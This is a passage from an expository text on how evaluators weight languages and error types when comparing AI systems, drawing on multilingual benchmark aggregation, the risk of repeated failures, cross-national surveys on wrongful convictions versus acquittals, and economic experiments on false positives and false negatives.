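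Derek Parfit described a position between these two, the *priority view*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that benefits to better-off people still count. Choudhury and Deshpande use "prioritarian" and "Rawlsian" as near synonyms, but philosophers usually distinguish them because the minimum gives the better off no weight. A power mean with p below 1 behaves much more like the priority view. The main difficulty with the priority view is that it doesn't specify how much more weight the worse off should get, so someone who accepts it could set p at 0 and buy A, or at −1 and buy B.

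A simpler compromise is to set a floor and choose the system with the highest mean among those that reach it. People in laboratory experiments often favour this rule. A floor above 50 but no higher than 75 would rule out A and leave B.

### Counting speakers or languages

The ministry's table gives each language the same weight, whether it has a thousand speakers or a hundred million. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, made this choice adjustable with an exponent, τ (tau). A language with n speakers gets a weight of

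n^τ / (the sum of n^τ over all languages).

The overall score is the sum of each language's weight times the technology's performance in that language, measured as a fraction of the best possible performance. The weights count every speaker equally at τ = 1 and every language equally at τ = 0.

Weighting languages by speakers, which counts people equally, helps a badly served group only if the group is large. Suppose language 5 has 100 million speakers and each of the others has 25 million. At τ = 0, A leads 83 to 80, as before. B overtakes A at about τ = 0.34, and at τ = 1, where the weighting by speakers is complete, B leads 78.1 to 70.6. But if language 5 has only 1 million speakers and each of the others has 100 million, weighting by speakers widens A's lead to 91.1 to 81.2.

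The exponent also changes which languages are priorities for investment. When Blasi and colleagues gave speakers most of the weight, the priorities were mainly large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which existing technology already served fairly well. When they balanced speakers and languages, the priorities included Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. When they gave languages more weight, the priorities shifted to the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

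Research followed neither principle closely. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate GDP of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of users did. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

The choice of τ greatly changes how much each Indian language counts. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 691.6 million speakers of Hindi and 1.6 million of Bodo. Hindi weighs 432 times as much as Bodo at τ = 1 and about 21 times as much at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0 the two languages weigh the same, so one Bodo speaker counts as much as 432 Hindi speakers. The speaker numbers include second and third languages, so multilingual people count more than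 once.

Khanuja and colleagues chose τ = 1, but they worried that a higher average might only make the "rich richer", so they added the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every language has the same score and approaches 1 when only one language scores above 0. For the ministry's assistants, it is 0.09 for A and 0.02 for B. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, instead reports a model's average alongside the gap between its best and worst languages, which was almost 50 points for GPT-4o.

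Neither measure of equality is enough on its own, because an assistant that scored 20 in every language would get a perfect result on both. Khanuja and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Gini coefficient alongside the speaker-weighted score. To choose which languages to label more training data for, they gave equal weight to raising that score and lowering the Gini coefficient, though they say users can change the weights.

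A tester can also weight languages by accident. Romanou and colleagues have 24,102 questions in Persian and 130 in Slovak. They give each language equal weight. If they had averaged over all the questions instead, Persian would have counted 185 times as much as Slovak because they found more Persian exams.

### Choosing models by the minimum

Choudhury and Deshpande reanalyzed published results to see which model each principle would have selected. One set of results covered four early multilingual models on nine tasks. XLM-R had the highest mean on all nine tasks, but MMTE had the highest minimum on three of them.

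| Task | XLM-R: mean, minimum | MMTE: mean, minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6, 15.9 | 72.3, 43.1 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4, 1.3 | 58.3, 3.9 |
| Answering questions | 65.1, 31.9 | 58.1, 49.9 |

These three reversals are very different. For parts of speech, MMTE's mean is 0.3 points lower and its minimum is more than 27 points higher, a trade almost anyone would accept. For names, its mean is 7.1 points lower and its minimum is 3.9 against the other model's 1.3, so neither model is useful in its worst language. Under a strict rule based on the minimum, both are clear wins for MMTE, but readers who see the mean and the minimum together can tell the two cases apart.

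In another set of results, developers trained each model in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in many. Spanish, Greek and Turkish were the best training languages by average score, but Swahili was the best by minimum score. Models trained in other languages usually did worst in Swahili, and training in Swahili presumably helped most with Swahili itself.

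The minimum is also much noisier than the mean. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of five languages, and it takes a 130-question test in each. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the lowest of the five will be about 76 on average, purely by chance. With 91 languages, the lowest will be about 71 on average. Adding languages therefore tends to lower every model's minimum, even if the models handle the new languages just as well.

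Averaging instead makes scores less noisy, because errors in different languages partly cancel out. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) gives every language equal weight in a test of grammar, and the standard error of its averages is at most 0.50 points.

Smaller groups make the noise worse. Romanou and colleagues divide their 91 languages into 127 pairs of language and country, because Spanish speakers in Bolivia and Spain need different local facts. But the Tanzanian part of the Swahili test has only nine questions, so a single answer moves the score by 11 points. Romanou and colleagues also warn against comparing results across languages, since each language has its own exams. The country with the lowest score may therefore just have the hardest exams.

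Choudhury and Deshpande advise testers to examine languages with unusually high or low scores and decide whether to include them before applying any rule. This protects against bad test sets, but it also lets the tester influence which model wins. If the ministry dropped language 5 as an outlier, the minimum would be 88 for A and 79 for B, and A would win under every rule. The ministry should decide what counts as an unreliable test before it sees the scores.

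Measuring *regret* avoids part of the problem with unequal exams. A system's regret in a language is how far its score falls below the best score any system achieved there, so a hard exam doesn't count against any system. A's largest regret is 25 points, in language 5, while B's is 11, in language 1. One of the ranking methods in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) balances the benefit to the whole group against the largest individual regret. However, adding a third system can change the order in which regret ranks the other two.

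### How often the rule changes the answer

The ministry's example is built so that the rules rank the systems differently. The rules can't rank two systems in opposite orders when one is at least as good as the other in every language, and this happens in practice. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages. In each of the 24 official EU languages, both commercial models scored higher than every open-weight model (one that anyone can download), so no weighting of those languages could put an open-weight model ahead.

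Changing the rule may leave most of a ranking intact even without such a clean sweep. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on long documents and combined three scores for each model in four ways. Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. Using the minimum instead moved one model by seven places when documents ran up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), but none by more than two when they ran up to a million. However, *ATLAS* compares kinds of task rather than languages, and three scores give fewer chances of one very bad result than 91 would.

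*PRISM-VLM* found larger shifts among 42 models, with some moving by as many as ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means. Most hardly moved, so the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, stayed at 0.94 or higher across the usual means and the minimum. That correlation is more reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether the ranking is broadly sound than for a company whose model fell ten places.

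The choice of rule matters most when two systems have similar averages but different weak spots. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) compared four models answering questions in 12 languages and simulated 1,000 repetitions of the test. Two of the models, Clarus-7B and Gemma 2 9B, ranked in one order in 75.5% of the repetitions under the arithmetic mean, and in the opposite order in 94.9% under the geometric mean. Clarus's scores were more uneven across languages, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points against 5.1 for Gemma. A tester who used only the geometric mean could have reported the order as nearly certain, when it depended on the choice of mean.

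A sound overall ranking can also put the wrong model first for a particular buyer. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average over the 91 languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of them. The difference was statistically significant in only eight, so for most languages the tests did not show that a buyer would do better with another model. A school system that works in one of those eight languages should still choose by the scores for its own language rather than the average.

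### The same system, used a thousand times

No rule for combining scores across languages shows how the risk of a failure grows with repeated use. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of conversations in each of the five languages. Its safety score is 99.9% in every language, so the mean, the minimum and every rule between them also give 99.9%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 20,000 conversations.

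A test of 1,000 conversations couldn't confirm a rate that low, because an assistant that fails in 0.3% of conversations would still have a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

Whether the 0.1% or the 63% matters more depends on the harm. If an assistant gives wrong bus times, the harm grows with the number of mistakes, so a buyer can rely mostly on the average rate. If an agent could delete a hospital's records, one failure may be a disaster, so the hospital should care about the chance of at least one failure.

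The 63% also depends on the failures being independent. The average would be the same if one kind of request in every thousand failed every time and the rest never did. A clinic that sent the same kind of request 1,000 times would then have a 99.9% chance of never seeing a failure and a 0.1% chance of seeing every request fail. Consistent failures like these concentrate the harm on a few users instead of spreading it over many, and those few are in much the same position as the speakers of language 5.

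## Surveys: which error people in different countries call worse

Metrics and summary rules contain weights, but mathematics can't determine which weights people would choose. Researchers have asked people in dozens of countries which error is worse in criminal trials. The question isn't about AI, but courts also make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. If a conviction is the positive, convicting an innocent person is a false positive and acquitting a guilty one is a false negative.

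### Blackstone's ratio and its rivals

Lawyers still quote the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1765 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Other writers have preferred very different numbers, many of which appear in Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt (2017), *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, and Uhl (2023), *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*. Voltaire's number was two, the English jurist John Fortescue's was twenty, Benjamin Franklin's was 100, and Charles Dickens wrote of "several thousand". Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, thought it better to execute ten innocent people than to leave one guilty person alive.

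Each ratio implies a standard of proof, which follows from the threshold rule 1/(1 + w).

| View | Error weight w | Probability of guilt needed to convict |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin | 1/100 | 99% |
| Fortescue | 1/20 | 95% |
| Blackstone | 1/10 | 91% |
| Voltaire | 1/2 | 67% |
| Both errors equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| Dzerzhinsky | 10 | 9% |

The ten-to-one ratio compares how bad the two errors are, but the number of each also depends on which cases come to court. A court that applied the 91% standard would therefore not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicted. If 1,000 defendants each had a 95% chance of being guilty, it would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and free nobody who was guilty.

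Defenders of the ratio argue that the state does harm when it punishes an innocent person, but only fails to prevent harm when a freed offender commits another crime. Critics reply that this distinction matters little to the next victim. Uhl retells a story about a law professor who asked "better for whom?" when he heard that it was better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed.

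### One question in 38 countries

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of researchers who run the same survey in many countries, has asked since 1985 which mistake is worse, convicting someone who is innocent or letting someone who is guilty go free. Respondents first read that all systems of justice make mistakes, and they can also answer "can't choose". Xiong and colleagues analysed the first four waves. In the 2006 wave, which had 48,641 respondents in 38 countries and territories, 62% said convicting the innocent was worse and 25% said freeing the guilty was.

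| 2006 | Convicting the innocent is worse | Freeing the guilty is worse | Can't choose or no answer | Convicting the innocent is worse, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 84% | 11% | 5% | 89% |
| Denmark | 82% | 12% | 6% | 87% |
| United States | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| Japan | 62% | 23% | 15% | 73% |
| Britain | 52% | 29% | 19% | 64% |
| South Africa | 39% | 45% | 15% | 46% |
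| Taiwan | 38% | 47% | 15% | 44% |
| China (separate survey, 2005) | 44% | 42% | 13% | 51% |

Norwegians were more than twice as likely as South Africans or Taiwanese to say that convicting the innocent was worse. South Africa, Taiwan and Cyprus were the only places in the 2006 wave where more people said that letting the guilty go free was worse. The Chinese figures come from a survey in which 10,372 people answered a nearly identical question.

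This question measures an error weight only very roughly, because an answer shows only whether a person's w is above or below 1. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is slightly worse than a wrongful acquittal gives the same answer as someone who agrees with Dickens, though the first would convict at a little over a 50% probability of guilt and the second would want more than 99.9%. So the table doesn't show that Norwegians would want a higher standard of proof than the British. The Norwegian majority is larger, but its members might each hold a milder view. To learn how strong the preference is, researchers have to make people trade one error against the other, as in an experiment in the United States and Norway.

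Even the order of the countries depends on whether researchers count people who didn't choose an error. When everyone is counted, the share who call convicting the innocent worse is higher in the United States than in Japan, but leaving out the undecided reverses the order. In Britain, leaving them out raises that share from about half to nearly two thirds. Xiong and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for excluding these people, and prefer to count "can't choose" as disagreement with Blackstone.

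People who can't choose don't all disagree with Blackstone. Someone who finds the errors equally bad has a w of 1 and does disagree with him. But another person might think it depends on the crime and agree with him about most crimes, and a third might never have thought about it. The 2006 data also left out the "can't choose" answers, so Xiong and colleagues treated every missing answer as "can't choose". It seems safest to report all three figures and not to make much of small gaps between countries.

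### Is support for Blackstone falling?

The share of people who said convicting the innocent was worse fell from 71% in 1985 to 62% in 2006. Xiong and colleagues read this as a worldwide decline in support for Blackstone's principle. They suggest that the public might accept a lower standard of proof for terrorism and mass murder, though they admit this is speculation.

The two figures come from different sets of countries. The survey covered six in 1985, 11 in 1990, 25 in 1996 and 38 in 2006. Only four of the original six were still there at the end:

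| Convicting the innocent is worse | 1985 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 71% | 60% |
| Britain | 67% | 52% |
| West Germany | 76% | 62% |
| United States | 62% | 68% |

The average for these four fell by almost nine points, about as much as the overall figure, so the new countries don't explain the fall. But the evidence for a decline since 1985 comes mostly from three of the four, and later entrants show a different pattern. The 1996 and 2006 waves have 22 samples in common, counting East and West Germany separately, and likewise Israeli Jews and Arabs. Across these samples, an average of 63% said in 1996 that convicting the innocent was worse, and 64% said so in 2006. The share fell in 12 samples and rose in 10.

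Xiong and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between countries, and it too showed a decline after 1985. Two thirds of the drop in the odds had happened by 1990, when the survey covered only 11 countries. It is fair to conclude that support fell in several rich countries in the late 1980s and 1990s, but not that it is falling around the world.

The American rise is partly due to a fall in the number of undecided people. On the General Social Survey's *verdict* question, which supplies the American data, the share of people who answered "can't choose" dropped from 15% in 1996 to 3% in 2006. Over the same decade, the share who said that convicting the innocent was worse rose from 60% to 68% of everyone asked, but fell from 73% to 71% of those who picked one of the two errors.

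The survey covered the subject again in 2016, in 35 countries, according to GESIS's *ISSP data on the role of government out now*. The American and German results don't show a continuing decline. In the United States, 75% of the 1,390 people asked said that convicting the innocent was worse, and 21% said that freeing the guilty was. Among those who chose one or the other, 78% said convicting the innocent was worse, the highest share since the question was first asked. In Germany the figures were 65% and 21%. Since 2006, the share who considered convicting the innocent worse had risen from 62% to 67% in the west and fallen from 61% to 59% in the east.

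### What people may have in mind

The question doesn't name a crime, but people's answers depend on the crime. Xiong and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Sommer and colleagues, who asked 256 students from the United States and Estonia how many guilty people they would release to keep one innocent person from being convicted. The median was below ten for murder and above 40 for embezzlement. These medians imply that the students would convict an accused murderer at less than 91% certainty but would want about 98% for an embezzler. Courts normally use one standard for both. Uhl notes that both national groups would release fewer guilty people in murder cases, though they ranked the seriousness of the crimes differently.

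If South Africans think of armed robbers when they hear "a guilty person" and Norwegians think of tax cheats, their answers could differ even if they would agree about any particular case. They may also expect different consequences from a wrong verdict, since freeing a guilty person does more damage where the police are unlikely to catch them again, and convicting an innocent person does more where prisons are dangerous. In either case, the gap between countries would reflect differences in crime and institutions more than differences in values.

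Givati (2019), in *Preferences for criminal justice error types*, tried to distinguish whether people prefer one error for practical reasons, such as fear of crime, or on principle, and found support for both explanations in American data. Across countries, these preferences correlate strongly with incarceration rates, but a correlation can't show whether public opinion affects incarceration rates or whether something else, such as crime, affects both.

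### When "equally bad" is an option

In a Texas trial, a defence lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio. Five agreed, 49 disagreed and seven were undecided. An appeal court later pointed out that people could disagree because they thought ten was the wrong number, or because they rejected the idea that any error was acceptable. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), who describe the case in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, think the usual survey question has a similar problem, because it doesn't let people say that the two errors are equally bad.

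Garrett and Mitchell noticed this by chance in an earlier study, in which 689 people rated the seriousness of each error from 1 to 6. The average was 5.78 for convicting an innocent person and 5.10 for failing to convict a guilty one, and 48% of people gave both errors the same rating. Garrett and Mitchell then asked more than 12,000 Americans, in seven studies, which error does more harm to society, and let them answer that the errors were equally bad. Of these respondents, 61% said the errors were equally bad, 25% said convicting the innocent did more harm, and 14% said failing to convict the guilty did.

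The result held up when the question offered five possible answers instead of three, with 63% still saying "equally bad". Most people were also equally worried about the two errors when they imagined themselves as jurors, in cases from first-degree murder to drunk driving. Most Democrats, Republicans and independents called the errors equally bad. Women were more likely than men to say this, and people with postgraduate education were more likely than others to say that convicting the innocent was worse.

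It is harder to say whether these people really have an error weight of 1. That weight would mean convicting anyone who was more likely guilty than not, which is the standard for a dispute over money. Some may have meant only that both errors are terrible and they didn't want to rank them. The six-point scale has the same weakness, because someone who thinks one error is twice as bad as the other might still give both a 6.

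Garrett and Mitchell measured in two ways how much worse people consider one error than the other. They first asked how much extra tax people would pay to reduce each error. Most would pay nothing or the same amount for both, but on average people offered $69 more to reduce wrongful convictions. They also asked people to divide 100 wrong verdicts between the two errors. The average answer was 39 wrongful convictions and 61 wrongful acquittals, and the most common was 50 of each.

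The second measure is not an error weight. If the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is even slightly worse than a wrongful acquittal should choose 100 wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions, and anyone who thinks the two are equally bad should not care how the 100 errors are divided. People who chose 50 of each were probably expressing a sense of balance, or perhaps taking the easiest way to reach 100.

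The answers do predict some behaviour, though. Given the same evidence in one mock trial, 58% of those who most wanted to avoid freeing the guilty voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes a follow-up by the same researchers and others. People's views about errors also affected whether, as eyewitnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger at a door. In a burglary case, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's ratio did not sway jurors inclined to convict.

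More Americans in these studies still call convicting the innocent worse than call freeing the guilty worse, so the international results stand. But the studies suggest that many people pick one error only because they have to. Garrett and Mitchell surveyed only Americans, so we don't know how much the Norwegian 84% would shrink if Norwegians could answer "equally bad".

They also point out that when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the guilty person usually stays free. One wrongful conviction can therefore include both errors. Content filters differ, because removing a harmless joke does not leave a threat online. Some people mind wrongful convictions partly because the real criminal is still free. That reason does not apply to wrongful removals, so a weight measured for courts may not suit software, even if the same person supplies it.

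### Differences within a country

Opinion varies a good deal within countries. In Britain in 2006, 56% of men and 48% of women said that convicting the innocent was worse, according to ARK's *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006*. The share was 43% among people aged 25 to 34 and 60% among those aged 65 or over.

Uhl found no support in the 2016 answers of 1,674 Germans for the idea that people fear the error most likely to hurt them. If they did, foreigners and poorer people might worry more about wrongful conviction, and women and older people about freed criminals. Income, sex and citizenship made no significant difference, and older people were *less* likely than younger ones to say that freeing the guilty was worse. Garrett and Mitchell had a similar result in the United States, where people's worries mattered more than their experiences. People who had been through an arrest, a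 false accusation or a serious crime, or had a close relative who had, didn't differ significantly from others in how they compared the errors.

Education and region mattered more in Germany.

| Germany, 2016 | Convicting the innocent is worse | Freeing the guilty is worse | Can't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 67% | 19% | 13% |
| East | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| Passed the Abitur, the university entrance exam | 73% | 14% | 13% |
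| Did not pass it | 61% | 24% | 15% |

People who thought that everyone should obey the law without exception were also more likely to say that freeing the guilty was worse, although the law requires courts to give defendants the benefit of the doubt. Uhl attributes much of the gap between east and west to this attitude, which was more common in the east. That seems too strong, because the odds of calling freeing the guilty worse were 1.39 times as high for East Germans as for similar West Germans before Uhl accounted for the attitude, and still 1.33 times as high afterwards. All the variables together explained little of the variation between individuals, so whether someone is East German, or even whether they left school without the Abitur, is a poor guide to which error they mind more.

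### False alarms in passenger screening

A Finnish study deals with a case closer to AI evaluation, the software that police in the European Union use to compare airline passengers' data with databases and with patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. A false positive is an innocent passenger whom the software flags. Real suspects are so rare that even a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year.

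Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and a colleague surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023 for *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers, some of whom software had flagged. Police checked the flagged passengers and found between zero and four real threats and between one and 30 false alarms, with the numbers varied at random. Respondents chose between finding criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts about real threats.

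Each answer sets a lower or upper limit on the number of false alarms the person would accept. Someone who saw ten and put security first would presumably accept more than ten, while someone who put privacy first would want fewer. From all the answers, Wernick and colleagues estimated that the acceptable number was 25.8 out of 200 for air travel and 22.1 for sea travel. Women accepted about 29% more false alarms than men in both cases.

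A rate of 25.8 out of 200 passengers, or 13%, would require police to check around 140,000 people a day across the EU. Wernick and colleagues think that Finns' high trust in the police may explain the result, and that people may find it hard to consider harm to others. Both explanations are plausible, but a survey in one country can't show whether people elsewhere would accept a lower rate. The estimates are also near the top of the range that respondents saw, so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions about people who would have accepted more than 30.

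The study mostly measures a wider attitude to security and privacy rather than how people weigh errors. Someone with a fixed weight should accept more false alarms when the system catches more criminals, but the number of real threats made no detectable difference. Accepting 26 false alarms would mean accepting 26 for each real threat if the police found one, 6.5 if they found four, and getting nothing in return if they found none. No single weight fits all three cases. The study also left out false negatives, so respondents never saw what harm a missed terrorist might do. Wernick and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack might change people's answers.

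### Free expression and protection from harm

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries in October and November 2024. TUM's *Global survey shows rejection of unrestricted freedom of expression* (2025) reports that 79% thought platforms should remove incitements to violence. The share was 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia but 63% in the United States.

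The survey also showed everyone the same hateful post, which called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Respondents could choose to leave it up, add a warning, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account. Overall, 72% wanted one of the last two, which the researchers call "hard moderation". The *Online Supplementary Materials* give the results by country:

| Country | Leave the post up | Warn or limit its reach | Remove it or suspend the account |
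|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Brazil | 4% | 15% | 81% |
| South Africa | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Germany | 6% | 20% | 73% |
| Australia | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| Slovakia | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| Sweden | 10% | 23% | 66% |
| Greece | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| United States | 14% | 29% | 56% |

The survey randomly varied the target of the post but kept the wording the same. In the United States, 60% wanted hard moderation when the post attacked someone's ethnic group, but only 48% did when it attacked someone's gender. South Africans were slightly more severe about gender than ethnicity.

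None of this measures how people weigh errors, because respondents knew what the post said and were deciding what a platform should do about it. Their disagreement is closer to one about how to label the post than about how to weigh errors. A German who wants platforms to delete such posts could still insist that a filter be almost certain before it deletes anything.

Another question is closer to a comparison of the two errors. People placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for freedom of speech) to 100 (a strong preference for protection from harm). Someone near 100 will probably mind missed threats more than wrongful removals. But the question doesn't mention mistakes, and an answer of 70 doesn't show how many wrongful removals a person would accept to avoid one missed threat. One person might choose 70 because they think online abuse is very harmful, and another because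 they think rules against it rarely silence anyone who matters.

The trial and platform surveys also rank countries differently. In 2006, 76% of the French and 68% of Americans said that convicting the innocent was worse than freeing the guilty. Yet of the ten countries in the platform survey, the French were the keenest to remove posts and Americans the least keen, so a general dislike of false positives would not explain both results. Political divisions among Germans also differed between the surveys. Uhl found almost no difference between left and right in how Germans compared the two trial errors, but Germans on the far right were 20 percentage points less likely than those on the far left to want hard moderation of the hateful post. To learn how Germans or the French weigh a filter's mistakes, a developer would therefore need to survey them about the filter itself.

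## Experiments: what people choose when someone bears the error

Survey answers don't affect whether anyone goes to prison, so respondents can say what sounds right. Economists try to avoid this problem by asking people to make decisions that affect someone, such as whether a stranger gets paid. Researchers can also state the odds of each error in these experiments, whereas people answering the question about criminal trials have to guess them.

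### Paying a claim that may be false

In *Second-Best Fairness*, Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2023) studied how people in the United States and Norway choose between giving some people more than they deserve and giving others less. The study had 26,500 participants from the general populations of both countries (Folkestad, 2023, *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review*). In the main experiment, each participant decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation. Only workers who had received no offer of work were entitled to it, so a claim could be false. HRZone, a trade publication for personnel managers, reports that participants were randomly given different information about how likely a false claim was.

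A positive here is a payment. Paying a false claim is a false positive, and refusing an honest one is a false negative.

Researchers can estimate a participant's error weight (w) by stating the chance that a claim is false. If that chance is 75%, refusing the claim would be a mistake only 25% of the time, so paying makes sense only for someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least three times as bad as a wrongful payment (w of 3 or more). Someone who refuses a claim with a 25% chance of being false has a w of 1/3 or less.

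Most people in both countries cared more about avoiding false negatives. This view was more common in Norway, while a larger share of Americans were more concerned about false positives, meaning payments to people who didn't deserve them. Right-wing participants were significantly more likely than others to be more concerned about false positives. Folkestad adds that most people strongly preferred avoiding one error over the other, whichever one it was. A compromise threshold halfway between two strongly opposed groups may therefore suit hardly anybody.

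Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *False positives and false negatives in distributive choices*. Online workers could either do a 15-minute word task or falsely report that they had done it, and 47.3% cheated. A thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians then each decided how to divide $16 between two groups of four workers. Everyone in the first group had done the task, but the second group contained between zero and four cheats. These 2,000 participants could pay $4 to each worker in the first group and nothing to the second, or pay $2 to all eight workers.

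| Cheats in the second group | False negatives if only the first group is paid | False positives if everyone is paid | Paying everyone is better if w is above | Share who paid everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 82% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | No weight is high enough | 14% |

The shares for one and three cheats come from the researchers' classification of participants, and the other three shares follow from their regression results. About 64% of participants were "false negative averse", meaning they would accept three false positives to avoid one false negative. Another 18.5% had the opposite preference, and 17.7% were in between. The researchers' slides give the first figure as 68.3%, but that would bring the total to more than 100%, and their separate figures for each political side also imply about 64%.

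Some of these people weren't weighing errors. About 14% paid everyone even when the whole second group had cheated and paying it prevented no false negatives. About 9% paid only the first group when nobody had cheated. They may have liked equal or unequal payments for their own sake, or may not have read the instructions carefully.

The choice also affected how much the honest workers earned. With three cheats, five workers had done the task. Paying only the first group gave those five an average of $3.20, but one of them got nothing. Paying everyone gave each of the five $2 and the three cheats $6 in total. So most participants accepted a lower average for the honest workers so that none went unpaid, which is partly a preference for the worst case over the average. The 2023 experiment is a cleaner test of how people weigh the two kinds of error because each participant ruled on a single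 claim.

Norwegians and Americans chose similarly in the earlier experiment. With one to three cheats, 72% of Norwegians and 67% of Americans paid everyone. The gap was only weakly significant, though it grew to almost eight points after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The political gap was wider, at 12 points. Of the right-wing participants, 49% were false negative averse, compared with 70% of the others. But the shares who were false positive averse were nearly equal, at 20% and 18%, so right-wing participants mostly held milder views rather than opposite ones. In the larger experiment, the share who were false positive averse did differ significantly.

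### Innocent people in court and at the benefits office

In the surveys about criminal trials, Norwegians were more likely than Americans to mind false positives (convicting the innocent), but when deciding about compensation, they were more likely to mind false negatives. A general dislike of one type of error can't explain both results.

Convicting an innocent defendant and refusing an honest claimant both involve someone in authority wronging a person who has done nothing wrong. The opposite errors let a guilty defendant or a dishonest claimant get away with it. People may therefore care more about who is harmed and who does the harm than about whether the mistake is a false positive or a false negative.

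| Decision | What "positive" means | Mistake that wrongs an innocent person | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Conviction | Convicting them | False positive |
| Compensation claim | Payment | Refusing to pay them | False negative |
| Software that looks for benefit fraud | Suspected fraud | Accusing them | False positive |

This inference rests on thin evidence from two countries. The survey and the experiment involved different people, years apart. Crime rates or prison conditions could explain the answers about trials, and Norwegians may be more willing to pay doubtful claims because they are used to a generous welfare state.

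Political differences don't fit the idea neatly either. Uhl found that people on the left and right in Germany were almost equally willing to accept wrongful convictions. If people on the right worried less about innocent individuals in general, they should have been more willing. Germans may differ from Americans and Norwegians, but researchers would need to put both decisions to the same people to find out.

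Even if the idea is right, it doesn't determine how strict a content filter should be. Removing a harmless post wrongs its author, and leaving up a threat puts an equally innocent target at risk. The platform silences the author, but someone else makes the threat, so people who care about who does the harm might mind the removal more. People who hold the platform responsible for everything it hosts would see no such difference.

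The timing of the question may matter too. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy ran six experiments with 3,484 American adults on policies that aim to punish everyone who does wrong, at the risk of punishing some innocent people, or to reward only those who do right, at the risk of leaving out some who deserve it. People accepted these risks more readily before any errors had occurred than afterwards. So if a company asks users about hypothetical mistakes before it launches a filter, they may support a stricter policy than they will tolerate once they see whose posts it removes.

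### Faster decisions, more wrongful refusals

The compensation experiments didn't involve AI. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. These rejections are false negatives if awarding benefits counts as a positive.

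Dong and colleagues did not vary the number of wrongful payments, so their results cannot establish how people weigh one error against the other. The results show how many extra wrongful rejections people would accept for a shorter wait, but not how many wrongful payments they would accept to avoid one wrongful rejection.

In the first of three studies, 987 Americans compared public servants, who took eight weeks to decide, with AI programs that were one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, shortening the wait by one week made up for an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections. In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain answered similar questions about Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit,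 and one week made up for 5 points.

The British respondents seem twice as tolerant of errors as the Americans, probably because of the way the researchers set up the question. The wait started at four weeks in Britain and eight in America, so cutting a week was twice as large a proportional reduction for the British. In both countries, cutting the wait by 1% made up for about 0.2 points more wrongful rejections. A third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, produced the same figure.

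The rate is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the third study's wording was ambiguous. Participants read that public servants wrongly rejected 30% of claims and that an AI program had, for example, a 50% higher chance of doing so. Some may have taken this to mean that the program wrongly rejected 45% of claims, and others 80%.

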